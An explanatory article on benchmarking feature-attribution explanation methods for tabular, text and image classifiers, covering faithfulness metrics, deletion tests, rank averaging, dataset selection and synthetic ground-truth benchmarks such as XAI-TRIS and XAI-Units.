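# Benchmarking explanation methods on tabular, text and image classifiers: choosing datasets and reporting average rankings

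## How explanation methods are compared

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. It might label a patient's record "flu" or "not flu", a film review "positive" or "negative", or a photograph as one of a thousand kinds of object. Most classifiers learn from labelled examples, and most give a probability for each class. A large neural network computes these probabilities using millions of learned numbers, and a person can learn very little from inspecting them about why the network made a particular prediction.

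Explanation methods try to explain why a classifier made a particular prediction. The most common kind, feature attribution, gives each feature of the input a score, called its attribution, for how much it influenced the prediction. A feature can be a column of a table, a word or a patch of an image. Researchers have proposed dozens of these methods, and they often disagree about the same prediction. To choose between them, researchers run several methods on the same data and classifiers, score the explanations with formulas called metrics, and rank the methods by their scores.

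### What an explanation looks like

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME with examples from tabular, text and image data. For a patient whom a classifier had labelled as having flu, the explanation is a short list of weighted symptoms, in which sneezing and headache count towards flu and the absence of fatigue counts against it. The text classifier sorts newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and gets 94% of unseen posts right, yet the explanation for one post puts weight on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. For photographs, LIME divides the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels and shows only the patches that raise the probability of the predicted class.

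Other image methods score every pixel and display the scores as a heatmap. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) includes a photograph of sheep in which the classifier also detected a cow, and the heatmap for "cow" highlights the only black sheep.

Seven methods recur in the comparisons. Four use either gradients (the rate at which the classifier's output changes when an input number changes slightly) or a related backward pass through the network.

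- LIME makes many copies of the input with random features switched off, records the classifier's prediction for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to those predictions, in which copies close to the original count most. The weights are the attributions.
- Kernel SHAP fits the same kind of sum, but weights the copies so that the result approximates Shapley values, a rule from game theory that credits each feature with the average change it makes when features join the input in random order.
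- Occlusion covers one part of the input at a time and records how far the prediction falls.
- Integrated Gradients averages the gradients along a straight line from a neutral reference input, such as a black image, to the real input, and multiplies the average by how far each feature moved.
- Expected Gradients repeats that calculation from many reference inputs drawn from the data and averages the results, so nobody has to pick a single reference.
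- Grad-CAM weights the internal maps of an image network's last convolutional layer by the gradient of the class score and adds them into one coarse heatmap.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score backwards through the network, splitting each neuron's share among the neurons that fed it, so that the total stays the same down to the input.

LIME, Kernel SHAP and occlusion need only the classifier's outputs. The other four need access to its internals.

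### Why the right explanation is usually unknown

Explanations are harder to test than classifiers. An experimenter can test a classifier by counting how often its predictions match the labels in a dataset, but ordinary datasets have no such labels for explanations. A correct label would have to state what the classifier relied on. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, that this would require knowing the model's internal reasoning, which is what the explanation is supposed to supply.

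Human judgement is a poor substitute because a classifier may rely on different evidence than a person would. Petsiuk and colleagues note that a classifier can learn to detect cows by the grass they stand on. An explanation that highlights the grass is then correct, but it scores badly against the marking of a person who marked the cow. The newsgroup explanation looked like a mistake, but "Posting" was a usable clue. Ribeiro and colleagues found that the word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the class "Atheism".

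Inspecting heatmaps by eye has the same problem. If the heatmap for a bird photograph highlights the sky, either the classifier relies on the sky or the explanation method has failed, and a viewer can't tell which from the heatmap alone. Dembinsky and colleagues add that authors who argue from a few pictures may be choosing ones that make their method look good.

A prediction may not have a single correct attribution. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives an example using the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ × x₂ and its output at (1, 1). With (0, 0) as the reference input, Integrated Gradients attributes ½ to each feature. With (1, 0) as the reference, it attributes 0 to the first feature and 1 to the second, because only the second input changes between the reference and (1, 1). Both attributions are correct for their reference inputs, even though the model and the prediction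 are the same.

Researchers can build datasets in which the correct explanation is known. For other datasets, they rely on metrics that each score an explanation on a property that a good explanation should have.

### Faithfulness, robustness and complexity

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth et al., 2024) presents LATEC, a benchmark that evaluates 17 explanation methods with 20 metrics, which it groups into three families.

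Faithfulness metrics measure how well an explanation reflects what the classifier relied on. Most of them alter the input and record how the prediction changes. Faithfulness Correlation, for example, repeatedly overwrites a random group of features and records how far the prediction falls. It then computes the correlation between these falls and the summed attributions of the overwritten features. A correlation near 1 means that the prediction fell further when the overwritten features had a higher total attribution.

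Robustness metrics measure how stable an explanation is when the input barely changes. Max-Sensitivity repeatedly adds small random noise to the input, recomputes the explanation each time, and keeps the largest change in the explanation.

Complexity metrics measure how concise an explanation is. One of them computes the entropy of the features' shares of the total attribution, and lower values are better. With five features, the entropy ranges from 0, when all the weight is on one feature, to ln 5 (about 1.61), when the weight is spread evenly. Klein and colleagues are wary of using complexity metrics for images because the formulas treat every pixel separately, so a compact blob from Grad-CAM scores as more complex than a handful of scattered pixels.

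Only faithfulness bears directly on whether the explanation is right. A procedure that returned the same heatmap for every photograph would be perfectly robust but uninformative. In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023) included such a procedure as a reference point. It puts a bright spot in the middle of the image, whatever the image shows. They also checked whether 14 metrics rank methods similarly and found no significant correlation between metrics from different families. A good robustness score is therefore weak evidence of a method's faithfulness.

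### A deletion test worked by hand

The deletion test, among the most widely used faithfulness metrics, removes features in order of importance, starting with the one the explanation scores highest. If the highest-scored features are the ones that matter, the prediction should drop sharply after the first few removals. Petsiuk and colleagues proposed the test for images in the form most papers now use, and *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) extends it to models that predict a number instead of a class.

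A classifier with a fixed number of inputs needs a value for each one, so "removing" a feature means overwriting it with a replacement value. Papers call this value the baseline, a term they also use for the reference input of Integrated Gradients. Petsiuk and colleagues set pixels to zero. Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, overwrite features with random draws from a standard normal distribution. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that the ranking of methods on this test is highly sensitive to the choice of baseline.

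An invented loan classifier with five features gives one applicant a 0.90 probability of repaying. Replacing a feature with the average applicant's value lowers that probability by a fixed amount: 0.40 for income, 0.20 for debt, 0.10 for years in the job, 0.05 for age and 0.05 for postcode. With all five replaced, the probability is 0.10. Explanation A ranks the features as income, debt, years in the job, age, postcode. Explanation B ranks them as age, debt, income, postcode, years in the job.

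| Features removed | A removes | Prediction under A | B removes | Prediction under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.90 | – | 0.90 |
| 1 | income | 0.50 | age | 0.85 |
| 2 | debt | 0.30 | debt | 0.65 |
| 3 | years in job | 0.20 | income | 0.25 |
| 4 | age | 0.15 | postcode | 0.20 |
| 5 | postcode | 0.10 | years in job | 0.10 |

The score is the area under the curve of prediction against the fraction of features removed. Each step is one fifth wide. Joining the points with straight lines, the area is one fifth of the sum of the four middle predictions plus half of the first and last:

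- A: 0.2 × (0.50 + 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.50) = 0.33
- B: 0.2 × (0.85 + 0.65 + 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.50) = 0.49

A lower area is better, so A does better than B. Removing the features in a random order gives 0.50 on average here, so B's 0.49 is barely better than random. A's 0.33 is the lowest area any order can reach for this applicant, and the highest is 0.67. Another applicant or classifier would have different limits, so a deletion score means little without other scores to compare it with. The test also uses only the order of the attributions, so B's area would still be 0.49 if it had given age nine tenths of all the credit instead of slightly more than debt.

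The companion insertion test starts from the fully overwritten input and restores features in the same order, so a larger area is better. A scores 0.67 and B scores 0.51. A benchmark repeats this for many inputs and averages the areas. Li and Ting use 100 inputs per dataset.

### From scores to ranks

A setting is one dataset paired with one classifier architecture, and experimenters compute the metrics within each setting. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, including how the data are split into training and test parts, how training proceeds, and which samples an explanation method or metric draws. LIME draws its altered copies at random, so a second seed can give different attributions for the same prediction. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats this sampling as a source of uncertainty in LIME's explanations. Some researchers therefore repeat the experiment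 with different seeds. The tabular comparison in *AGOP-IxG* (2026) gives means and spreads over four seeds (0, 1, 2 and 42).

The pool is the set of explanation methods being compared. A method's rank on one metric in one setting is one plus the number of methods in the pool that scored better, so the best method has rank 1. Tied methods usually each get the mean of the places they occupy.

For example, Petsiuk and colleagues compared their method, RISE, with three others on ImageNet photographs, using two neural networks, ResNet50 and VGG16. RISE feeds the classifier thousands of randomly masked copies of a photograph and averages the masks, weighting each by the probability the classifier gave to the class being explained. Each network gives one ranking of the four methods, based on the area under the deletion curve.

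| Method | ResNet50 score | ResNet50 rank | VGG16 score | VGG16 rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.1076 | 1 | 0.0980 | 1 |
| LIME | 0.1217 | 2 | 0.1014 | 2 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.1232 | 3 | 0.1087 | 3 |
| Occlusion (sliding window) | 0.1421 | 4 | 0.1158 | 4 |

The insertion scores give the same order in both settings, but ranks don't show how far apart the methods are. On ResNet50, LIME beats Grad-CAM by 0.0015 and Grad-CAM beats occlusion by 0.0189, yet each gap counts as one place. On VGG16, RISE's first place is less secure than it looks in the table, because RISE leads LIME by 0.0034 and its own score had a standard deviation of 0.0025 over three independent runs.

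Researchers accept this loss because metrics have different scales. Klein and colleagues use ranks because, they argue, raw metric scores have no meaning on their own and can be extremely skewed. Ranks are also easy to combine, and researchers who test several settings or metrics often average each method's ranks into a single number.

Tables like this help practitioners answer the question "What XAI method should I (not) use for my problem?", as Klein and colleagues phrase it (XAI means explainable AI). Based on their rankings, Klein and colleagues recommend Expected Gradients as a first choice in many situations. None of the 18 earlier studies they reviewed had tested this method.

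Average rankings are also used to decide whether a new method is an advance. *VARSHAP* (2025) compares a variance-based relative of SHAP with SHAP and LIME by average rank. Li and Ting do the same for DFAX, which scores a feature by how typical its value is of the predicted class compared with the other classes. Over ten tabular, text and image datasets, the two versions of DFAX have average deletion ranks of 1.5 and 1.6, and the next best method has 4.1. Li and Ting conclude that DFAX significantly outperforms the other methods. They also included random attributions as a check, and on the insertion test SHAP had a worse average rank than random, 7.3 against 6.4. A reader who took the table at face value would replace SHAP with DFAX based on ten datasets with one classifier each.

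## How papers choose datasets, and what the choice represents

Whether ten datasets are enough to prefer DFAX to SHAP depends on what they represent. Experimenters choose datasets for at least three reasons, and the results support a different conclusion in each case.

A dataset can be one draw from a wider population of tasks, such as all the two-class tables in a public repository. The benchmark then estimates how often a method would win on untried tables. Suppose a method beats SHAP on eight of ten tables drawn at random. The best estimate is that it wins on 80% of the population, but the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 44% to 97%. The interval is valid only if the experimenters choose the tables without regard to the results, which they would not be doing if they tried fifteen tables and reported the best ten.

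A dataset can also be the task a user cares about. A bank that wants to explain its loan classifier needs its own applicants' records, and adding nine public datasets wouldn't improve its answer. The result holds for that bank as long as its applicants and classifier stay much the same, but a hospital can't rely on it.

Experimenters may also pick a dataset because earlier papers used it. Readers can then compare the new scores with the old ones, provided that the data, the classifier and the metric match. But readers learn little about other tasks from these scores, so the scores don't justify concluding that a method is better in general.

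### Image papers and ImageNet

*On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2024) tabulates the datasets and classifiers used in fifteen earlier papers, including those that introduced Integrated Gradients and LRP. Twelve of the fifteen use ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and a thirteenth uses Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version. Six of the twelve use no other dataset, and five of those six test only one network.

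The fifteen papers are a selection, so these counts don't measure ImageNet's share of the whole field. They do show which datasets a newcomer has to use to compare results with well-known papers. ImageNet also takes less work. Duan and colleagues could use ready-trained networks for ImageNet and for Places-365, a dataset of scenes, but had to train their own for Food-101 (photographs of dishes) and NWPU-RESISC45 (aerial and satellite images). They chose these four datasets to cover different domains and found that rankings can differ widely between settings.

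Sometimes the metric determines the dataset. *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) uses a 50-category subset of ImageNet because it comes with maps of where each object is, which are needed to check whether explanations fall on the object. That's a sensible reason, but the choice restricts the test to photographs for which somebody has drawn these maps.

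### Tabular datasets: OpenXAI and BEExAI

For tables, Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, offer a ready-made benchmark with one synthetic dataset and seven real ones:

| Dataset | Subject | Rows | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | loans | 1,000 | 20 |
| HELOC | home-equity credit | 9,871 | 23 |
| Adult Income | income | 45,222 | 13 |
| COMPAS | criminal justice | 6,172 | 7 |
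| Give Me Some Credit | lending | 102,209 | 10 |
| Pima Indians Diabetes | diabetes | 768 | 8 |
| Framingham Heart Study | heart disease | 3,658 | 15 |

Agarwal and colleagues chose seven datasets that explanation researchers already used widely, and they describe the seven as highly diverse in domain, size, number of features, class balance and feature type. The sizes do vary a lot, but all seven datasets describe people, three concern credit, and none has more than 23 features. A method that wins on all seven has done well on tables of personal data with few features. It would need further testing before anyone could expect similar results on sensor readings or chemical measurements.

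*BEExAI* (Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry, 2024) selects its datasets, largely by rule, from two collections that other researchers had curated from OpenML, a public repository. The paper reports a total of 50 datasets in its text, but its tables add up to 53.

- 45 come from a collection called inria-soda/tabular-benchmark. Sithakoul and colleagues took all its two-class datasets. From its regression datasets, where the model predicts a number, they dropped ten with an R² below 0.3. (R² is the share of the variation that a model reproduces: 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.) The 45 datasets have between 2,043 and 752,128 rows and between 3 and 359 features.
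- Eight come from OpenML-CC18, a suite of 72 classification tasks. Each has more than two classes, more than 500 training rows and fewer than 300 features after encoding.

This is the closest of these benchmarks to a sample from a population. Rather than all tabular data, that population is roughly the tables that people uploaded to OpenML, that two groups of curators kept, and that a standard model can learn.

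Using the larger collection changes some of the results. Sithakoul and colleagues tested explanations of a neural network on one dataset, Diamonds, with a faithfulness metric called monotonicity. DeepLift, another method that works backwards through the network, scored 0.975, against 0.825 for SHAP and 0.700 for LIME. With only this dataset, DeepLift would have been the clear winner on monotonicity. Over all the datasets, SHAP came first on this metric 33% of the time, DeepLift 32% and LIME 28%. On four other faithfulness metrics, SHAP was at or near the top on Diamonds and also came first on more than 59% of the datasets, but nobody could have known from Diamonds alone that these results would hold up and the monotonicity result would not.

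### One name, several tables

Newer papers continue to use datasets from OpenXAI. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) uses five datasets, including German Credit, Adult and HELOC, and describes them as common in risk assessment and explainability research. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) includes German Credit and COMPAS because their columns have meanings that a written explanation can use. *CoAX* (2026), which studies how people interpret explanations, follows earlier work in using Adult, Wine Quality and Forest Cover, and aims to limit the effect of participants' prior knowledge. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) uses German Credit and COMPAS in a longer list that also includes datasets on mushrooms and sonar signals.

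The names match, but the tables often don't:

| Dataset | Source | Rows | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | Agarwal and colleagues | 1,000 | 20 |
| German Credit | *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* | 1,000 | 11 |
| COMPAS | Agarwal and colleagues | 6,172 | 7 |
| COMPAS | *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* | 6,172 | 10 |
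| COMPAS | *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* | 7,214 | 7 |
| Adult | Agarwal and colleagues | 45,222 | 13 |
| Adult | *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* | 998,700 | 10 |

The second version of Adult is 22 times as large as the first, so they can't be the same data. *CoAX* keeps only five features of each dataset. A familiar dataset is useful mainly because it makes results comparable, and these differences remove much of that benefit. For example, a deletion score on German Credit with 11 features is hard to compare with one on the 20-feature version.

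Classifiers also struggle with German Credit, which makes it a weaker stand-in for real lending. Of its 1,000 applicants, 30% are bad risks, so a program that called everyone a good risk would be right 70% of the time. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* reports an accuracy of 76.4%. A lender would have little reason to deploy a classifier that is only slightly more accurate than a constant guess. The dataset still has some use for comparing explanation methods, because an explanation can be perfectly faithful to a weak classifier. But the methods may rank differently on weak and strong classifiers, a question Sithakoul and colleagues left to future work.

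### Text

Public text collections such as IMDb (film reviews labelled positive or negative) and AG News (news articles sorted by topic) are convenient in much the same way as ImageNet. The labels come with the data, and anyone can read the words an explanation highlights. These collections are probably popular more because of this convenience than because of any argument that they represent text in general.

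Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Text Classification*, compared methods on one real-world dataset. They argue that methods must be tested on a real application because their theoretical guarantees may fail in a particular domain or dataset. This is a good reason to test on the task a user cares about, but it is also a reason not to generalise from one dataset, since different guarantees may fail in another domain. Yet in their summary, they state one of their main findings, that explanations made of feature scores have higher fidelity than those made of rules, without limiting it to the dataset they tested.

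The habit extends to research on models that combine data types. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a systematic review of explainability for such models, concludes that researchers often don't use datasets systematically to assess explanations. The datasets it covers include collections of restaurant, film, fashion and wine reviews, many of them built for other purposes, such as sentiment analysis.

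### A property of the data can decide the winner

The choice of datasets matters mainly because the ranking of explanation methods can change from one dataset to another. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) show one way this can happen.

Their metric assumes that a good explanation should hold enough information to reconstruct the model's predictions. They turn each explanation into one curve per feature, which gives the effect of every value of that feature. For an unseen row, they read each curve at the row's value for that feature and add the readings. The score is the R² between these sums and the model's predictions. They fit only the overall level, so a method can't score higher because of a learner trained on its explanations.

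Partial dependence, one of the methods, produces such curves directly. For each value v of a feature, it sets the feature to v in every row, leaves the other columns unchanged and averages the model's predictions. SHAP gives separate attributions for each row, so Selbæk and Hammer sort rows into 20 bins by the feature's value and average the attributions within each bin.

A hypothetical model that multiplies two features, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ × x₂, illustrates the role of the data. Both features follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is ρ.

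- Partial dependence fixes x₁ at v and averages v × x₂ over all rows. Since x₂ averages 0, the curve is flat, and so is the curve for x₂. Their sum never changes, so it reproduces none of the variation in the model's predictions.
- SHAP starts from the average prediction, which is ρ, and splits the rest equally, so each feature gets (x₁x₂ − ρ)/2. Among rows with x₁ = v, the other feature averages ρv. The SHAP curve for x₁ is therefore ρ(v² − 1)/2. Adding both curves to the average prediction gives ρ(x₁² + x₂²)/2.

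Comparing this last expression with x₁x₂ gives R² = 1 − (1 − ρ²)²/(1 + ρ²).

| Correlation between the features | R², partial dependence | R², SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.98 |

The model, the methods and the metric are the same in every row of the table. The methods tie when the features are uncorrelated. When the correlation is high, x₁ nearly determines x₂, so a curve for x₁ alone can approximate their product.

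Selbæk and Hammer prove that, when features are independent, adding up the partial dependence curves gives the lowest mean squared error of any approximation that sums one-feature curves. SHAP can at best match this error, and estimation noise will tend to make it slightly worse.

Selbæk and Hammer use 13 real datasets from OpenML, on subjects from abalone shells and concrete to spam emails and wine, and nine synthetic datasets, each with 2,000 rows and eight features. The features are independent in five of the synthetic datasets. They use four kinds of model: random forests, gradient boosting, a small neural network and a support vector machine. They repeat each test on 20 splits of the data, then average the results so that each dataset counts once.

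| Data | SHAP's R² minus partial dependence's | SHAP ahead on |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, independent features | −0.005 | 0 of 5 |
| Real, dependent features | +0.096 | 12 of 13 |

Partial dependence wins every time on the five synthetic designs, by a tiny margin, while SHAP clearly wins on the real tables. A paper that used only one of these groups would report a result that was correct for its own data, but the winner would depend on which group it used.

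Dependence is the most plausible explanation for the reversal, because the proof predicts the synthetic result and fails to apply in exactly the cases where SHAP does better. But real tables differ from the synthetic ones in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the reversal comes from dependence.

SHAP's lead also depends on how heavily the metric penalizes errors of scale. When Selbæk and Hammer rescale each curve with a regression, partial dependence rises from 0.702 to 0.805 on the real data and SHAP from 0.798 to 0.823. The lead drops from 0.096 to 0.018, so many of the partial dependence curves had roughly the right shape but the wrong scale.

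The binning step alone doesn't account for SHAP's result. In the invented model, averaging the predictions themselves by x₁ would give a curve of the same shape as SHAP's, without any explanation method. But when Selbæk and Hammer tried this on the real datasets, again with rescaling, the binned predictions scored 0.781, below both SHAP and partial dependence.

### Why German Credit drops out

Selbæk and Hammer exclude any dataset in which more than 60% of the columns have only two values after encoding. Most models need numbers, so experimenters usually encode a categorical column as one column of zeros and ones per category. A column with four kinds of housing becomes four columns. In OpenXAI, this encoding expands German Credit from 20 features to 60.

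A curve over a yes/no column has only two points, and a straight line always passes through two points. Partial dependence, SHAP and LIME can't disagree about the shape of the effect, because there is only one possible shape. An ordinary linear model on the same columns could represent anything that the curves can. Selbæk and Hammer conclude that such a table can't separate the methods whatever their merits, and their rule removes German Credit. (This is slightly too strong for their unfitted score, because two methods can still disagree about the height of the step.)

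Excluding German Credit makes sense for a metric based on curves. The dataset can still be useful for a deletion test, which depends on the order of the features and can separate methods on yes/no columns. But the exclusion narrows the result, because SHAP's lead over partial dependence holds for tables with mostly continuous columns and may not hold for a loan table with mostly categorical ones.

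### Choosing a subset in advance

Experimenters who can't test on every dataset could look for a few that give the same ranking as a large collection. Gusev and Zaytsev (2026), in *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, studied how to find such datasets. They ranked predictive models, not explanation methods, but the selection problem is the same.

Gusev and Zaytsev describe each dataset by a list of numbers, such as its size or statistics of its contents, without looking at how the competing models perform on it. To choose a subset, a procedure called farthest-first starts with the most unusual dataset and repeatedly adds the one least like those already chosen. They then compare the model rankings from the subset and the full collection by Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order. With 112 time-series datasets, their best strategy reached a correlation of 0.95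 using five.

Random subsets also did well. The table below gives averages over subset sizes from 2 to 20, calculated from their published totals. "Top place" is the mean reciprocal rank, which is sensitive to what ranks first. For both measures, 1 is perfect.

| Collection | Order, farthest-first | Order, random | Top place, farthest-first | Top place, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time series (112 datasets, 35 models) | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
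| Text (57 tasks, 31 models) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Recommender systems (30 datasets, 9 models) | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

Farthest-first preserved the overall order better for time series and text, but not for recommender systems. For text, it was much worse at preserving the top of the ranking, which is a problem for papers whose main claim is that their method ranks first.

The averages also don't show how far the correlation can fall with an unlucky choice of datasets. To keep the lower end of the correlation's confidence interval at 0.90 or higher, a typical strategy needed 11 time-series datasets or 12 text tasks. For recommender systems, no strategy reached that level with 20 datasets.

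How well choosing datasets by their descriptions works depends on whether the descriptions capture what changes the ranking. When Gusev and Zaytsev simulated a benchmark and hid the useful part of the descriptions in noise, farthest-first lost most of its advantage over random choice. For explanation methods, the number of rows may be a poor description. Selbæk and Hammer's results suggest two better candidates: how strongly the features depend on one another, and how many columns have only two values.

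A simpler precaution is to fix the list of datasets before seeing any scores. In *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026) did this when they tested TICL³, a predictor that produces its own explanations. They chose ten datasets from OpenML-CC18 before tuning how features are scored, and they name all ten. The datasets cover subjects such as banknotes, handwritten digits, eucalyptus trees and chess positions. They also fixed the split and the 50 rows to explain in each dataset.

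Fixing the list stops experimenters from dropping datasets on which their method does badly, but it doesn't make the ten datasets representative. Eisenberg and colleagues list the fixed subset among their limitations. They also used one random split per dataset, with seed 42. On their deletion metric, TICL³ scored 0.470, just ahead of a rival method, INVASE, at 0.458. We can't tell from one split whether a different division of the same data would reverse that order.

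### What wide coverage costs

The same paper gives the best case for testing on few datasets, which is computing time. Eisenberg and colleagues measured predictive accuracy in 386 evaluations across four benchmark collections, but tested explanations of real data on only ten datasets. LIME took an estimated 14.6 seconds to explain one prediction, and Kernel SHAP took an estimated 53.7 seconds. At 50 explanations per dataset, running Kernel SHAP on all 386 would take 12 days for one classifier and one seed.

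Most of that time is spent running the predictor. TICL³ takes about 27 milliseconds per prediction and LIME uses 500 predictions per explanation, so the predictions alone take 13.5 seconds. With a classifier that takes a tenth of a millisecond, they would take a twentieth of a second. Sithakoul and colleagues covered their whole collection with two kinds of model, five seeds and 1,000 rows per dataset, using one 64-core processor and one graphics card. Computing time is therefore a weak reason to stop at three datasets when testing ordinary tabular classifiers, though it is a real constraint for slow predictors and large image networks.

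When the total number of explanations is fixed, experimenters can get a more precise estimate for the wider population of datasets by using more datasets and fewer rows from each. Suppose that a method's average lead varies between datasets with a standard deviation of 0.10, and that its lead varies between rows of one dataset with a standard deviation of 0.30. With 500 explanations in total, 50 rows from each of ten datasets give a standard error of √(0.10²/10 + 0.30²/500) = 0.034, while ten rows from each of 50 datasets give √(0.10²/50 + 0.30²/500) = 0.019. The advantage is smaller in practice because each new dataset needs its own trained classifier.

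If even that is impractical, the experimenters can make a narrower claim. A careful test on one dataset is good evidence about that dataset, which may be all that a user with the same task needs.

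## Datasets in which the right explanation is known

Natural datasets don't come with correct explanations. Researchers can instead build a dataset in which only certain features, called the ground truth, determine the label. They then train a classifier on it and check whether an explanation method gives those features the highest attributions. Some researchers build the classifier too, setting its weights by hand so that they know exactly how it computes its output.

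A good score on a constructed dataset is a reason to use an explanation method on natural data only if the experimenters know which features determine the label, the classifier relies on those features, and methods that do well on constructed data also do well on natural data.

### XAI-TRIS: shapes hidden in noise

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, built images of 64 by 64 pixels by combining a background with tetrominoes, the four-block shapes from the game Tetris. In three of their four problems they add the two parts:

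image = α × shape + (1 − α) × background

A larger α makes the shape easier to see.

| Problem | How the two classes differ |
|---|---|
| Linear | A T near the top left, or an L near the bottom right |
| Multiplicative | The same shapes and places, but the shape scales the background instead of adding to it |
| Moving shapes | A T or an L anywhere in the image, turned by a multiple of 90 degrees |
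| XOR | Both shapes in every image: one class adds both or subtracts both, the other adds one and subtracts the other |

Each problem comes with three backgrounds: independent noise in every pixel, blurred noise, and greyscale ImageNet photographs. Clark and colleagues trained a fully connected network and a convolutional network on each combination, plus a logistic regression on the linear problem. They set α so that average test accuracy reached at least 80%, and explained only images that every suitable classifier classified correctly.

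The benchmark covers 16 explanation methods and four baselines that don't use the classifier: two edge detectors, random numbers, and the image itself. Precision is the fraction of the k top-scoring pixels that belong to the ground truth, where k is the number of pixels in the ground truth. Earth mover's distance measures how far the attribution would have to move to match the ground truth. Mass accuracy is the share of the total attribution that falls on the ground truth.

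An edge detector called the Laplace filter beat nearly every explanation method on the moving-shapes and XOR problems when the backgrounds were blurred. For moving shapes with the fully connected network, it came first outright on both earth mover's distance and mass accuracy. This reflects badly on the explanation methods, because the filter gives the same map whatever the classifier has learned. The methods did better on precision, where most of them beat the baselines in most combinations of problem and classifier.

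The ranking of the methods also changed between problems, and Clark and colleagues declined to name a best one. PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which are designed to separate the signal in each neuron's input from the noise, did well on the linear problem and best on XOR, but poorly when the shapes moved. LIME did poorly on every problem at this image size, but better on an 8-by-8 version.

They also advise interpreting the moving-shapes results cautiously. To reach the required accuracy on blurred backgrounds, they had to raise α to 0.375, compared with 0.02 for the linear problem. This made the shapes unusually easy to see, which helps an edge detector.

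### XAI-Units: building the network as well

*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea of software unit tests, which each check one small piece of a program, to explanation methods. Each of its tabular tests pairs a synthetic dataset with a small hand-built network that shows one behaviour. In the interaction test, a yes/no feature switches the weight of a numerical feature between two values. In the conflict test, a yes/no feature cancels a numerical feature's effect.

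Because Lee and colleagues know each network's formula, they can calculate the expected attributions by replacing inputs with a reference value, usually 0. The score is the mean squared difference between the expected attributions and a method's attributions, so lower is better. They ran the same tests on ordinary trained networks, with five runs of each.

| Method | Conflict, hand-built | Conflict, trained | Interaction, hand-built | Interaction, trained |
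|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLift | 0.175 | 0.061 | 0.000 | 0.089 |
| Gradient × input | 0.175 | 0.108 | 0.000 | 0.124 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.084 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.470 | 0.574 | 0.128 | 0.131 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.055 | 0.068 | 0.073 | 0.074 |
| LIME, ordinary regression | 0.179 | 0.253 | 0.099 | 0.104 |
| LIME, lasso regression | 0.092 | 0.113 | 0.090 | 0.093 |

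The methods ranked differently on the trained networks than on the hand-built ones. Three methods were perfect on the hand-built interaction network, but Shapley value sampling, which was fourth there, came first on the trained ones. The Spearman correlation between the two orders, calculated from the published averages, is 0.48 for interaction and 0.52 for conflict. It is 0.83 for networks that compute a logical AND and 0.79 for those that compute an OR, but only 0.27 for a test in which a feature's value of zero carries meaning. These figures are rough because there are only seven methods and several ties. The trained interaction scores also vary between runs, with standard deviations of 0.07 to 0.11. On the simplest test, a plain weighted sum, the methods could hardly be ranked because no method's error exceeded 0.006 on either kind of network.

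The conflict test shows how much an explanation method's results can depend on the network. In the hand-built network, the cancelling feature pushes hidden neurons to zero, where their gradients are also zero, so gradient-based methods attribute nothing to either feature. Lee and colleagues suggest that trained networks spread the cancellation over many neurons, which leaves some gradient. This can't be the whole explanation for Integrated Gradients, because its attributions depend only on the function a network computes, not on how the neurons compute it. The trained networks must have computed a different function from the hand-built one, which is consistent with their mean squared prediction error of 0.16 on this test.

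Hand-built networks are very useful for finding faulty software. One test includes features that don't affect the predicted probabilities and so should get no credit. Every method scored 0.000 on the hand-built network except DeepLift, which scored 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced the error to a misplaced normalisation step in Captum, a widely used library, and correcting it brought DeepLift's score to 0.000.

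Their text test gave a more consistent ranking. They fine-tuned a small language model to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt, and five explanation methods ranked in the same order on two versions of the model.

### Which pixels count as the answer

Even when the shape's location is known, it can still be unclear which pixels an explanation should highlight. In the linear XAI-TRIS problem, the ground truth for an image with a T includes the empty place where an L would go, because the L's absence is as informative as the T. For other images, an explanation might reasonably trace an object's outline or mark its centre.

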